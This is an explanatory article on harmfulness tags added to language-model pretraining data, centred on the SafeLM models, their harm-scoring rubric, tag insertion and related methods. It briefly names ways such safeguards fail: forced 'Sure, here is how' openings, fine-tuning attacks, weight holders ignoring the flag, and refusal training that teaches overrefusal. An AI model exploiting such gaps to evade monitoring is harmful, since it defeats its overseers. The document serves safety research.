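# Harmfulness Tags in Safety-Pretrained Language Models

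## What a harmfulness tag is and the 2025 models that used one

A harmfulness tag is a marker that developers insert into harmful training text so that a language model learns to predict the marker wherever text is harmful. The software that runs the model can later check the probability the model gives the marker at each point, and steer away from continuations where it is high. The main example is SafeLM, a family of open language models with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Maini, Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and two companies described in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). Besides using the tag, they filtered the training text, rewrote harmful passages, and added refusal dialogues and moral-education text.

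Maini and colleagues describe a single tag, "potentially unsafe content", which they add only to text that an automatic scoring step has rated unsafe. That step uses a six-level scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), but the tag's wording does not change with the score. They describe no tag for safe text, which goes into training unmarked.

### How a model comes to predict a tag

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model works through billions of tokens, much of it web text, and adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens $x_1,\ldots,x_T$, training pushes down the loss

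$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}).$$

The tag requires no change to this formula. As Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, it is one more token in the vocabulary, and the model has to predict it like any other. If harmful documents contain the tag at about one position in twenty, the rate SafeLM used, and safe documents never contain it, a model that can tell them apart lowers its loss by giving the tag a probability of around 5% in harmful documents and close to zero in safe ones. The tag probability then works as a running estimate of harmfulness, which the model produces through ordinary prediction.

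A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text and hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example requests and answers, to which developers usually add examples of refusal. Users may then train the assistant again on their own data, which is called benign fine-tuning when the data is harmless. The SafeLM experiments use GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, for this step.

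The usual measure at all these stages is the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers give the model a set of harmful prompts, and a second model judges whether each answer is harmful. The ASR is the share of prompts whose answers are judged harmful, so lower is safer.

### Why put a warning into the training data

Most developers work on safety after pretraining. They collect human ratings of a model's answers, or write down principles for good answers, and train the pretrained model to prefer the better ones. Sam and colleagues cite several studies that found this kind of safety to be shallow. Its effect is often concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, adversarial prompts can bypass it, and benign fine-tuning can erode it. Maini and colleagues summarize the problem as "alignment is not unlearning". They argue that later training teaches a model to withhold what it learned from the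 web but doesn't remove it. They cite research on machine unlearning, which has found it very hard to remove what a model has learned.

Maini and colleagues give two reasons against deleting harmful text from the pretraining data. First, deletion also removes facts. One web page they discuss is the catalogue entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which is disturbing but also a historical record. Second, a model never trained on harmful text may not recognise a harmful request. When they pretrained a model only on text with a score of 0, its ASR after benign fine-tuning was five percentage points higher than that of a model pretrained on the raw data.

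The second reason is more surprising, and earlier evidence on it is mixed. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested filtering as one of several ways to get cleaner output from small models. Filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted text on all three of their tasks, although on two of them it also reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. This is compatible with Maini and colleagues' result because the two teams measured different things. Korbak and colleagues mostly let the model write unprompted and counted what was offensive, and a model that has read few insults will write few. Maini and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned model for harmful help and counted how often it complied. Filtering could easily make a model write less offensive text but comply with more harmful requests.

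Tagging avoids the choice between leaving harmful text as it is and throwing it away. The text stays in, with a warning attached.

### Earlier tokens of the same kind

Korbak and colleagues put such warnings into pretraining two years before SafeLM, adapting an older technique for controlling a model's style or topic. In their method, conditional training, a scoring program rates each sentence of the training text, or each line if the text is computer code. The method then puts a "good" control token before each sentence or line whose score clears a threshold and a "bad" one before the rest. The model learns what both kinds look like, and users prompt it with the "good" token to get clean output.

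The experiments were small, using models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens, but the effect was large. Unprompted samples from an ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the conditional model, where the score is the probability that a text is toxic. However, the program that scored the samples had also labelled the training data, so the scores are not an independent test of the model.

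Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the labels need to be present during pretraining. They took ordinary models that had gone through 50% or 90% of the training data and used control tokens for the rest. On the task of not leaking personal information, where lower is better, the model trained with control tokens throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model that had them for the last half of training and 0.0023 for the one that had them for roughly the last tenth. (The paper gives "3.3B tokens" beside that last figure, evidently a slip for 330 million.) The gap was wider under adversarial prompting, where the model trained with control tokens throughout took ten rounds to become as leaky as a fine-tuned model was after one. This is the best early evidence that the timing of the labels matters, though it comes from models less than a tenth the size of SafeLM.

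The next two efforts nevertheless introduced their tokens in fine-tuning, which takes far less compute. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) wanted to make refusals adjustable. A developer may want a model to refuse illegal requests, ill-posed questions and questions beyond its knowledge, and may want it to be stricter about some of these than others. They trained the model to begin each reply with a "refuse" or "respond" token. The developer can then set how probable the "refuse" token must be before the model declines. Here the token labels the reply that follows, and the text after a "refuse" token is itself a safe refusal.

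The closest forerunner of the SafeLM tag marks the harmful text itself. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, fine-tuned three existing chat models, from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, to produce a "red flag" token in the middle of a harmful answer. They took harmful answers and picked a random position in each. Their training loss has three terms:

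- one raises the probability of the red flag at the positions up to the chosen one;
- another holds the model's predictions after the flag close to what they were before fine-tuning;
- the last does the same for ordinary, harmless conversations.

No term in the training loss makes the harmful answer itself more likely, and the model does not have to learn a refusal in its place. The operator monitors the probability of the flag and intervenes when it passes a threshold, which Xhonneux and colleagues set at 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third. Because the flag can appear anywhere in an answer, it still works when an attacker has forced the model to begin with "Sure, here is how". The method assumes that the operator controls the user's access to the model. Xhonneux and colleagues state that it offers no protection against someone who has the model's weights, since that person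 can ignore the flag and read the answer. The same must be true of any open model with a harmfulness tag, including SafeLM.

Maini and colleagues present their tag as a natural extension of this line of work to pretraining. They expected a model trained with the tag throughout pretraining to form a deeper association between the tag and harmful content, and to keep harmful and harmless text further apart in its internal representations. They also expected this association to survive benign fine-tuning, which they thought would erase an association learned late, as it does other late safety training.

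The SafeLM paper somewhat overstates how new it was to add such tokens during pretraining. In making that claim, it lists Korbak and colleagues among those who added tokens in fine-tuning, although a few lines earlier it correctly describes the same work as pretraining. The idea had also been tried at large scale. Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers of PaLM 2, a large Google model from 2023, put control tokens into a fraction of its pretraining data and got good results on toxicity. SafeLM's additions are more specific. It uses a single tag instead of the pair used by Korbak and colleagues, and places it at random positions inside a harmful text instead of in front of each sentence. When the model generates text, the tag serves as a warning to watch for, whereas the earlier "good" token was given to the model as an instruction. SafeLM also applied the method in a fully described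 training run that outsiders can at least partly inspect.

### What the SafeLM team released

The preprint of *Safety Pretraining* appeared on April 23, 2025, with nine authors from Carnegie Mellon, some of whom are also affiliated with DatologyAI, which curates training data, or Gray Swan AI, a security company. Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and Dylan Sam contributed equally, and J. Zico Kolter is the last author. The paper then appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with Matt Fredrikson as a tenth author. Both abstracts report the same main result, a fall in ASR from 38.8% to 8.4% for the package as a whole.

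SafeLM borrows its architecture and most of its training settings from SmolLM2, a series of small open models. The training mixture starts from the same sources too: educational web pages, programming questions and answers, mathematics, and synthetic textbook-style writing. According to the model card, Locus Lab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, the run covered 600 billion tokens, in batches of 1,024 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, which works out at roughly 286,000 training steps. (Locus Lab is Kolter's research group.)

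The release itself came in pieces. On the project site Maini and colleagues announced that all code, data and weights were open-source, yet in October 2025 the entries for both models, for the training code and for the "report cards" on dataset safety still read "Stay Tuned!". The models have since arrived. By October 2026 the lab's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Locus Lab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, listed both the base model and the instruction-tuned one, together with these datasets:

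| Dataset | Contents | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb annotated | Web text with annotations | 176 million |
| SafeWeb | Harmful web text, rewritten | 14.8 million |
| Moral Education | Harmful material turned into moral lessons | 2.81 million |
| RefuseWeb | Dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 1.65 million |
| jb-completions | Harmful prompts for testing base models | 990 |

Maini and colleagues put SafeWeb at 100 billion tokens, though they also mention a synthetic dataset of 300 billion in their preprint and do not explain the difference. Their safety classifier is also public, and Locus Lab's *safety_data* contains files whose names match the four sources of the classifier's training examples. Judging by its name, the public classifier is built on a "large" text-embedding model, whereas the team scored SafeLM's pretraining data with the "base" version, paired with a general-purpose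 language model. The public classifier would therefore probably give somewhat different scores to the same web pages.

A bigger catch concerns the tag. It appears nowhere on the base model's card, and nowhere on the card of the instruction-tuned model, Locus Lab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*. Both cards list scoring, rephrasing and refusal training. The loading instructions on each point to a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) whose name spells out its ingredients as "rephrase", "refusal" and "moral_ed", with no mention of tags or metadata. Meanwhile the lab's page also lists research checkpoints with much longer names, several of which contain "metadata_5p", presumably metadata at 5%. One of these combines that label with "60p", which would fit the follow-up study, where Sam and colleagues introduced the tag and the other measures at different points in pretraining. (All five authors of that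 study also worked on SafeLM, so it is not an independent replication.)

The two models now called SafeLM on Hugging Face most likely had the data interventions but not the tag, and the tagged models are most likely the ones with the long names. File names are weak evidence for this, so a researcher who wants to try the tag should first check that the model's vocabulary contains it, and should probably start from a "metadata" checkpoint.

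## Scoring web text for harm and deciding what to do with each score

SafeLM's developers had hundreds of billions of tokens to score, too many to read themselves. They wrote a rubric for harm, had a commercial model apply it to a sample of web pages, and then scored the rest with two programs that were cheaper to run. The scores determine whether a page enters training unchanged, is rewritten, or is used as source material for a refusal. They also determine which text gets the harmfulness tag, so any scoring error carries over to the tag.

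### The six levels

Maini and colleagues gave the rubric to a language model as a prompt, along with the text to score. In the table, the level 4 example comes from the prompt, and the other examples are illustrations that fit the rubric's criteria.

| Score | Name | Some of the criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | No profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activity | A recipe for lentil soup |
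| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild swearing, references to alcohol, casual mentions of stressful topics | A travel diary that mentions a few beers |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults; mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer | A blog post that recommends ginger tea for nausea |
| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crimes | A short news item about a burglary |
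| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed advice that could lead to harm | A call to overthrow the government because it is corrupt |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts, private personal data | A post that gives someone's home address and urges readers to attack them |

The model starts at 0 and gives the highest level whose criteria the text meets. It doesn't add up points, so a single sentence can determine the score of a long page. It also returns a short reason for the score, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice".

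This scale uses one score for both whether a text is dangerous and whether it suits a general audience that includes children. Text suggesting ginger tea for nausea scores 2 because no licensed medical professional endorsed the remedy. A burglary report can score 3 even though it doesn't encourage burglary. The prompt tells the model to consider context and tone, but most of its criteria list topics and wording, and few distinguish mentioning a harm from promoting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a general problem for data filtering, because whether data is harmful depends on its context.

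*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes HarmFormer, which rates each web page as safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm. The topical rating is for pages that discuss a harmful subject without being harmful themselves, which would include the catalogue entry for the Duluth lynching postcard. On SafeLM's single scale, that entry has to be scored somewhere between mild swearing and hate speech.

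### Two scorers for the whole corpus

Maini and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply the rubric to a sample of FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. They held back part of the scored sample as a reference for testing other scorers. Two smaller programs then scored the pretraining data.

Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, received the same rubric prompt. The team chose it after trying five small models on 128 FineWeb pages. The LLaMA models among them had failed to return properly formatted answers about a quarter of the time, so the team began each answer for the model in the required format. That format puts the score before the reason. Maini and colleagues credit the written reasons with improving the scores, but a language model generates text in order, so a reason written after the score can't affect it.

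The other scorer is a fine-tuned version of gte-base, a text-embedding model with 137 million parameters. An embedding model represents a passage's meaning as a list of numbers, and the team added a final layer that maps those numbers to the six levels. They trained their embedding classifiers on 30,000 FineWeb pages, most of them safe, and 3,000 examples from each of three more toxic sources: the message board 4chan, the ToxiGen collection of machine-generated hate speech, and the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments. The total is 39,000 examples, although the figure in the paper's abstract is only 10,000.

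Because most web pages score 0, a classifier can get a low training loss by giving nearly everything a 0. To prevent this, Maini and colleagues gave harmful examples extra weight. If $q(s_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct score $s_i$ of text $x_i$, the loss becomes

$$-\sum_i w_i \log q(s_i \mid x_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i = 0 \\ \lambda & \text{if } s_i > 0. \end{cases}$$

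They set $\lambda$ to 100 for the larger embedding models and do not give its value for gte-base. In a simplified version with only two levels, safe and harmful, if pages of a certain kind are harmful with probability $P$, the weighted loss favours the harmful label when $\lambda P > 1-P$, or equivalently $P > 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 100$, the classifier should flag any page that has more than about a 1% chance of being harmful.

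Two other choices also raise a page's score. The classifier scores a long page in chunks of up to 512 tokens and keeps the highest chunk score, so a page of ten chunks has ten chances of a false alarm. The team then kept the higher of the page's gte-base and Qwen scores.

The researchers kept the higher of the two scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. A harmful page is therefore treated as safe only if both scorers give it a 0. The rule does not correct scores that are too high.

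### How well the scores match the reference

Maini and colleagues compared scorers on the held-back pages, which they describe as data from FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb's educational subset. The published counts include 3,001 of these pages. GPT-4o-mini gave a score of 0 to 2,548 of them (85%) and a score of 3 or more to only 151.

Recall is the share of harmful pages that a scorer catches. The team measured it with two definitions of harmful, a score of at least 1 and at least 3. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are harmful, and F1 combines the two as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. The F1 figures below are averages over the six levels, so the rare level 5 counts as much as the common level 0.

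| Scorer | Average F1 | Recall, score 1 or more | Recall, score 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | – | 10.4% | 26.5% |
| gte-base | 0.41 | 77.5% | 68.2% |
| gte-large | 0.45 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.33 | 90.1% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 0.36 | 95.4% | 74.8% |

Keeping the higher score raised recall but lowered the average F1 below that of gte-base alone. The pair misses 4.6% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or more. If the two scorers' mistakes were independent, the pair would miss about 2.4%, so their mistakes overlap more than chance would predict.

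The two outside tools did very badly, and Maini and colleagues conclude that existing filters perform very poorly on this task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these tools. Llama Guard is Meta's model for checking conversations with an AI system, and its developers never meant it to catch a casual "damn" or a minor personal insult, though failing to flag either counts as a miss at the lower threshold. The embedding classifiers, by contrast, were trained on labels made with this rubric, and Qwen had the rubric in its prompt. The results are harder to excuse for pages scoring 3 or more, since Llama Guard still missed nearly three quarters of them.

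All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so recall of 95% means that the pair finds 95% of the text GPT-4o-mini rates as at least minimally unsafe. The team also mentions some human scores, but doesn't report how often they matched GPT-4o-mini's.

The published results for the pair are also inconsistent. Besides recall figures, the paper has grids that count how many pages with each reference score received each predicted score. For gte-base and Qwen separately, these counts match the recall figures exactly. For the pair, they imply a recall of 87% at scores of 3 or more, but the table has 75%. The pair's grid also conflicts with the rule the team describes. It shows 126 pages with a combined score of 5, but gte-base gave a 5 to 72 pages and Qwen to 19, so the rule could produce at most 91. The team may have drawn the grid from another version of the scorers. Because of these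 conflicts, the combined counts at high scores are unreliable, and the counts for the two separate scorers are a better guide.

### Harmless pages with high scores

Maini and colleagues give three examples of small models badly overrating the harm in a text. LLaMA 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a computer science student who built robotic sunglasses. The article opens with a joke about the earth ending in "a merciful ball of fire", and the model's stated reason was a suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure. A smaller LLaMA model gave a 3 to an article on rainfall forecasts for a valley in British Columbia, and the stated reason was "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity". Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, for "illegal activity".

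The final scores for SafeLM's data came from Qwen 2.5-7B and an embedding classifier, although Maini and colleagues also list LLaMA 3.1-8B among the models they used for scoring. The LLaMA models tended to give safe pages a 4 or 5, which shows why high recall alone is a poor reason to pick a scorer. But Qwen and the embedding classifier also raise many false alarms. Of the 2,548 pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 0, Qwen gave 621 (24%) a higher score, nearly always a 1 or 2. The embedding classifier flagged far fewer safe pages, 191, but its scores for them were more extreme, including 20 scores of 4 or 5.

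When most text is safe, even a modest rate of false alarms swamps the true ones. Take some purely illustrative numbers. Out of 100,000 pages, 2,000 are harmful. A scorer catches 95% of those, which is 1,900 pages, and wrongly flags 10% of the 98,000 harmless ones, which is 9,800. It has flagged 11,700 pages, and 84% of them are harmless. In general, if a share $\pi$ of pages is harmful, recall is $r$ and the scorer wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless pages, then the harmless share of everything it flags is

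$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + r\pi}.$$

If a developer inserts a tag at 5% of positions in every flagged page, the damage from scoring errors depends on where they fall. If they are random, the model can't predict which harmless pages will contain tags, so it learns a tag probability of 0.5% on harmless pages (10% of 5%) and 4.75% on harmful ones (95% of 5%). The errors narrow the gap, but a nearly tenfold difference is still easy to use. If instead the 9,800 false alarms are all pages of health advice, and the scorer flags every such page, the model learns a tag probability of 5% on health advice. That is slightly higher than on harmful text, so the tag signals health advice at least as strongly as harm.

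Real errors probably fall between these cases. But the rubric makes the second kind likely because it assigns a 2 to health advice without a disclaimer, so even a scorer that followed it perfectly would give that score.

According to the combined grid, the pair of scorers flagged 671 of the 2,548 safe pages. Despite the grid's problems, this number is plausible because it falls between 621 and 812, the range possible under the rule. Those 671 pages are 61% of all the pages the pair flagged.

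*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also reports errors among high scores. In an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated severe, re-annotation confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration lookups, spam, source code and safety data sheets. The researchers kept a cautious threshold anyway because a false alarm did little damage, only adding a reflection to a harmless page. A false alarm can do more damage in SafeLM, where a flagged page may be rewritten, turned into a refusal or tagged.

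### What each score leads to

Maini and colleagues leave pages with a harm score of 0 unchanged. An AI model rewrites pages with scores of 1 to 3, which the team calls rephrasing or recontextualization. The team considered pages with scores of 4 or 5 too toxic for rephrasing, so it turns them into refusal dialogues and then uses those dialogues to produce moral-education texts.

**SafeWeb** contains over 100 billion tokens of web pages rewritten by LLaMA 3.1-8B, using a prompt picked at random for each page. The prompts specify formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a TED-style talk or a conversation between friends, nearly always for middle-school students. Maini and colleagues mention 12 prompts but print seven. Most of these include instructions to keep all the core ideas, explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read on its own. An early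 prompt for a high-level summary produced sanitised text that skipped important details, and a second produced text that was sometimes long-winded and still left out key points. A prompt for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best.

The team's showcase example of rephrasing is the Duluth postcard. The original entry gives the city and the year, 1920, describes two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child has seen an old picture of people hanging from trees and asks a parent about it. The parent explains that these were called lynchings, that they are a painful part of the country's history, and that they often had to do with racism. The rewrite is careful in tone and adds an explanation of the harm. Rephrasing was meant to keep the facts, but the printed part of the conversation leaves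 out the city, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade, and it adds trees, which the original does not mention. The rewrite continues beyond the printed part and may recover some of the missing facts.

In the combined grid, 600 of the 833 pages with scores of 1 to 3 were false alarms, since GPT-4o-mini had given them a 0. If the real corpus was similar, most of SafeWeb consists of harmless pages that LLaMA rewrote under instructions to treat them as a very sensitive topic.

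**RefuseWeb** turns each page scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue. A user asks for something that contains the page's problematic elements, and an assistant politely declines, explains why and, where appropriate, offers an alternative. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that the model being trained would see refusals from many kinds of speaker. Scoring errors do the most harm at this level. If a page about robotic sunglasses is scored 4, the generating model must either invent a harmful request or write a refusal of a harmless one. Training on refusals of harmless requests would teach the model to overrefuse.

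**Moral Education** starts from the RefuseWeb dialogues. LLaMA 3.1-8B rewrote each one as a short third-person article with headings, in the style of an ethics blog or a school website. The article keeps the ethical point and drops the exchange between user and assistant.

To check the rewriting, the team counted how often harmful phrases from 14 categories appeared in the text before and after. The rewritten text contained far fewer. This is weak evidence because the phrase lists are crude. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline" and "do it yourself", so pages that direct readers to help and pages about home improvement both count as harmful.

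### The missing threshold for the tag

It is clear which scores lead to a rewrite and which to a refusal, but not which lead to a harmfulness tag. Maini and colleagues write in their preprint that they tag every segment scored as unsafe, but they don't state what score counts as unsafe. They mention using 600,000 scored samples to refine their filtering thresholds but don't give the thresholds. The abstract of their conference version describes sorting web data into safe and unsafe, also without a cut-off. Sam and colleagues, who reuse the datasets, write only that the tag marks an example as harmful.

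The most literal reading is that any score above 0 triggers the tag. The rubric calls only level 0 safe, the team says it cares most about recall at scores of 1 or more, and it never puts the tag in "otherwise safe content". A threshold of 3 is also possible, since that is the team's other dividing line when comparing scorers.

On the held-back pages, a threshold of 1 would tag more than a third of all text, including the travel diary with the beers. A threshold of 3 would tag between 7% and 11%, depending on how much the two scorers overlap. The tag would mean something like "not suitable for everyone" at the lower threshold and something closer to the ordinary sense of "harmful" at the higher one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* does state its threshold, a score of 3, which 4.7% of its documents reach.

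It is also unclear how much harmful text was left to tag, because neither team reports it. If rewrites replace every page scored 1 to 3, and dialogues and articles replace every page scored higher, no harmful originals remain. But Sam and colleagues refer to "metadata-annotated unsafe data" in the training mixture, so the tagged models presumably saw original harmful pages alongside the rewritten ones.

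## Inserting the tag into training text

Once the scorers have rated a text unsafe, a short program adds the tags. Maini and colleagues print it in an appendix:

1. Copy the first word of the text.
2. Before each later word, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below the insertion rate $p$, write the tag and then the word. Otherwise write only the word.

SafeLM uses $p = 0.05$. Safe text never goes through the program. A harmful text can't begin or end with a tag, and two tags never stand next to each other.

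Suppose the scorers flag this sentence for its insult:

> Anyone who supports that team is an idiot and deserves to be laughed out of town.

It has 16 words, so there are 15 places for a tag. If the draws before "who", "supports", "that" and "team" are 0.62, 0.18, 0.91 and 0.40, the program copies those words as they are. If the draw before "is" comes out at 0.03, a tag goes in there. If no later draw falls below 0.05, the model trains on this:

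> Anyone who supports that team **TAG** is an idiot and deserves to be laughed out of town.

The tag's position does not depend on the insult. It could as easily have come before "town". A sentence this short has a 46% chance of getting no tag. A text of $n$ words gets $p(n-1)$ tags on average, or about 50 for 1,000 words, though the number usually falls between 36 and 64.

The training loss stays the same, so the model also trains on the harmful words around the tags and becomes better at producing those words, as it would without tags. The red flag method of Xhonneux and colleagues avoids this.

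Because the loss is unchanged, the model also learns what kind of text follows a tag. Typing the tag into a prompt should therefore produce a more harmful continuation, much as the "bad" token of Korbak and colleagues does. The SafeLM papers report no test of this.

### What an ideal model would learn

The insertion program determines how high the tag probability should be, but neither SafeLM paper derives the value. The derivation here assumes an ideal model, meaning one that has learned the statistics of its training data perfectly.

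Suppose that after some stretch of text the next item is a tag in a share $q$ of cases. If the model gives the tag a probability of $m$, the average loss from predicting "tag" or "no tag" is

$$-q\log m-(1-q)\log(1-m),$$

which is lowest when $m = q$. An ideal model therefore gives the tag its true frequency.

Now let $c$ be the text so far, including any tags, and let $H$ mean that the scorers labelled the document harmful. If they did, the chance of a tag before the next word is $p$, whatever the words are. If they didn't, it is zero. So

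$$P(\text{tag}\mid c) = p\cdot P(H\mid c) + 0\cdot\bigl(1-P(H\mid c)\bigr) = p\cdot P(H\mid c).$$

The formula holds wherever the program could insert a tag. It has several consequences:

- The tag probability can't exceed 5%, and it gets there only when the model is certain that the document has a harmful label.
- Once a tag has appeared, the model is certain, because safe documents never contain one. The tag probability then stays at 5% for the rest of the document, however innocent the text becomes.
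- Right after a tag it drops to zero for one step, because the program always writes a word next.

Dividing the tag probability by 0.05 gives the model's estimate of the probability that the document has a harmful label. For example, a tag probability of 2% corresponds to a 40% chance of a harmful label. The tag probability therefore serves as a harm classifier inside the language model, trained on the scorers' labels, including their mistakes.

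Unlike the scorers, this classifier hasn't seen the whole page. A page gets the score of its worst chunk, so a forum thread that is polite for 900 words and ends in a slur may count as harmful. If the program runs on the whole thread, the polite part receives about 45 tags. The model then learns to assign a higher tag probability to the sort of polite thread that tends to end badly. The tag probability is therefore partly a forecast, which helps if a decoder must act before the harm is on the page, but it is also higher for similar threads that stay harmless. Maini and colleagues write that they tag each unsafe "segment", but they don't define the term. If they tagged pieces smaller than whole pages, the tag probability would be less of a forecast and fewer harmless paragraphs would get tags.

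Reading the tag's probability directly is better than waiting for the model to write the tag, because that probability stays low even when the text is certainly harmful. Under plain sampling, the tag would appear in such a text only about once every 20 words, and a decoder that always takes the most likely token might never write it.

The red flag's probability has no such ceiling. At the positions where Xhonneux and colleagues train the flag, their loss has no term for the ordinary next word, so it lets the flag's probability approach 100% in harmful answers. Their alarm thresholds of 0.1% and 1% would therefore mean something different in SafeLM, where, by the formula, a tag probability of 0.1% corresponds to only a 2% chance of a harmful label.

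### Harmful text with no tags in it

The formula has a less welcome consequence. Since $c$ includes the tags so far, it also includes their absence. A long text without a tag is probably safe, because a harmful one would very likely have had a tag by then. After $m$ places where a tag could have appeared and didn't, the odds of a harmful label are

$$\frac{P(H\mid c)}{1-P(H\mid c)} = (1-p)^m \times (\text{odds from the words alone}).$$

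Suppose the words alone make a harmful label 99% likely, which is odds of 99 to 1. With $p = 0.05$, an ideal model's tag probability would fall as follows:

| Tag-free places so far | Chance of a harmful label | Tag probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 4.95% |
| 20 | 97% | 4.9% |
| 60 | 82% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

Users don't put tags in their requests, and a decoder that steers away from the tag won't put any in the answer. Long harmful texts therefore nearly always lack tags when the model is in use, although they nearly always contain them in training. An ideal model would treat the missing tags as evidence that the text is harmless, so the longer a harmful conversation went on, the lower the probability it would assign to the conversation being harmful.

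A real model is unlikely to count tag-free words this precisely, and in a very harmful text each new sentence may add enough evidence to make up for the missing tags. Still, ordinary training does push the model in this direction, and one could easily check for the effect by measuring the tag probability along long harmful texts. The SafeLM papers don't report this measurement, but Xhonneux and colleagues made a similar one for the red flag. They put harmful prompts after several turns of harmless conversation, in chats of up to about 2,000 tokens, and found that the flag's probability did not fall as the chats grew longer. This is encouraging for flags in general, but it may not hold for SafeLM, because the red-flag loss trains the flag at every position up to the chosen one and so never teaches the model that a missing flag is a sign of safety.

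### Many scattered tags or one at the start

A single tag at the start of each harmful document would be almost useless for monitoring what the model writes. At the first position, the model has no text to go on, so the ideal tag probability is the share of harmful documents in the training data, the same for every text. At every later position, that probability is zero. The tag can still serve as an instruction to the model, and it would be simpler than the method of Korbak and colleagues, who put a token in front of each sentence.

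A tag placed only at the front would also work poorly for long documents. SafeLM was trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, so a 5,000-token page spans at least three. Only the first would contain the tag, and the model would train on the rest of the page as unmarked harmful text. With tags scattered throughout the page, all but very short pieces would probably contain at least one.

In the closest experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues compared their randomly placed flag with one fixed at the first position of the assistant's reply, after the model has read the request. The two did about equally well when attackers supplied the first words of the answer, sampled many answers, or disabled the model's internal refusal signal. The fixed flag did slightly worse against attacks that directly optimise the model's numerical input.

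The randomly placed flag and the fixed flag differed clearly only after a fine-tuning attack. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 100 harmful examples and then added the flag training back as a separate module of weights. The randomly placed flag still picked out harmful answers, but the fixed flag had a much worse trade-off between catching them and raising false alarms, and applying its module several times didn't help.

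This supports variable placement, but not SafeLM's exact scheme. Xhonneux and colleagues chose one position per answer, drawn from a distribution that favours early ones. They also trained the fixed-position version with a different loss, which includes the words of the harmful answer, so placement may not explain the whole gap. They fine-tuned finished chat models, whereas SafeLM's tags were added during pretraining.

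Maini and colleagues say that their ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, will cover "placement strategies" as well as insertion rates. The tag ablations they report compare different insertion rates, and compare pretraining with fine-tuning, but don't compare placements. The support for scattering tags in pretraining therefore comes from the argument about monitoring and from one fine-tuning experiment that used a different loss.

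### Words or tokens

The printed program goes through the text word by word. Sam and colleagues instead describe a 5% chance of inserting the tag at each token position, although they say they reuse the datasets from the earlier work. One of the two descriptions may be imprecise.

The difference between the token rule and the word rule is small in training but could matter when the model is used. English text has roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so a 1,000-word text would get about 65 tags under the token rule and 50 under the word rule. The token rule could also put a tag in the middle of a word.

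Under the word rule, an ideal model gives the tag a probability of zero inside a word, whatever the text is about. A decoder that compares candidate continuations by tag probability might then favour one that stops partway through a word over an equally harmful one that ends with a complete word. The token rule avoids this problem. Anyone rebuilding the method would do well to insert the tags after splitting the text into tokens, or to compare tag probabilities only at the ends of words.

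### Marking harmful text only

Unlike Korbak and colleagues, Maini and colleagues left safe text unmarked when they trained SafeLM, explaining that the tag should be a dedicated sign of unsafe content. This also saves training tokens, since tags at 5% of positions in all text would take up nearly 29 billion of SafeLM's 600 billion. It keeps ordinary output free of tags too, because a model that had learned to insert "safe" tags in safe text would also do so when responding to users.

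When only harmful documents carry tags, a stretch of text without tags is evidence that the document is safe. If safe documents carried a "safe" tag at the same 5% rate, untagged stretches would be equally common in both kinds of document, and the absence of tags would not help the model tell them apart. The factor $(1-p)^m$ would cancel out of the odds, and the tag probability would depend only on the words. A developer could then hide the "safe" tags from users. Neither SafeLM paper compares the two designs.

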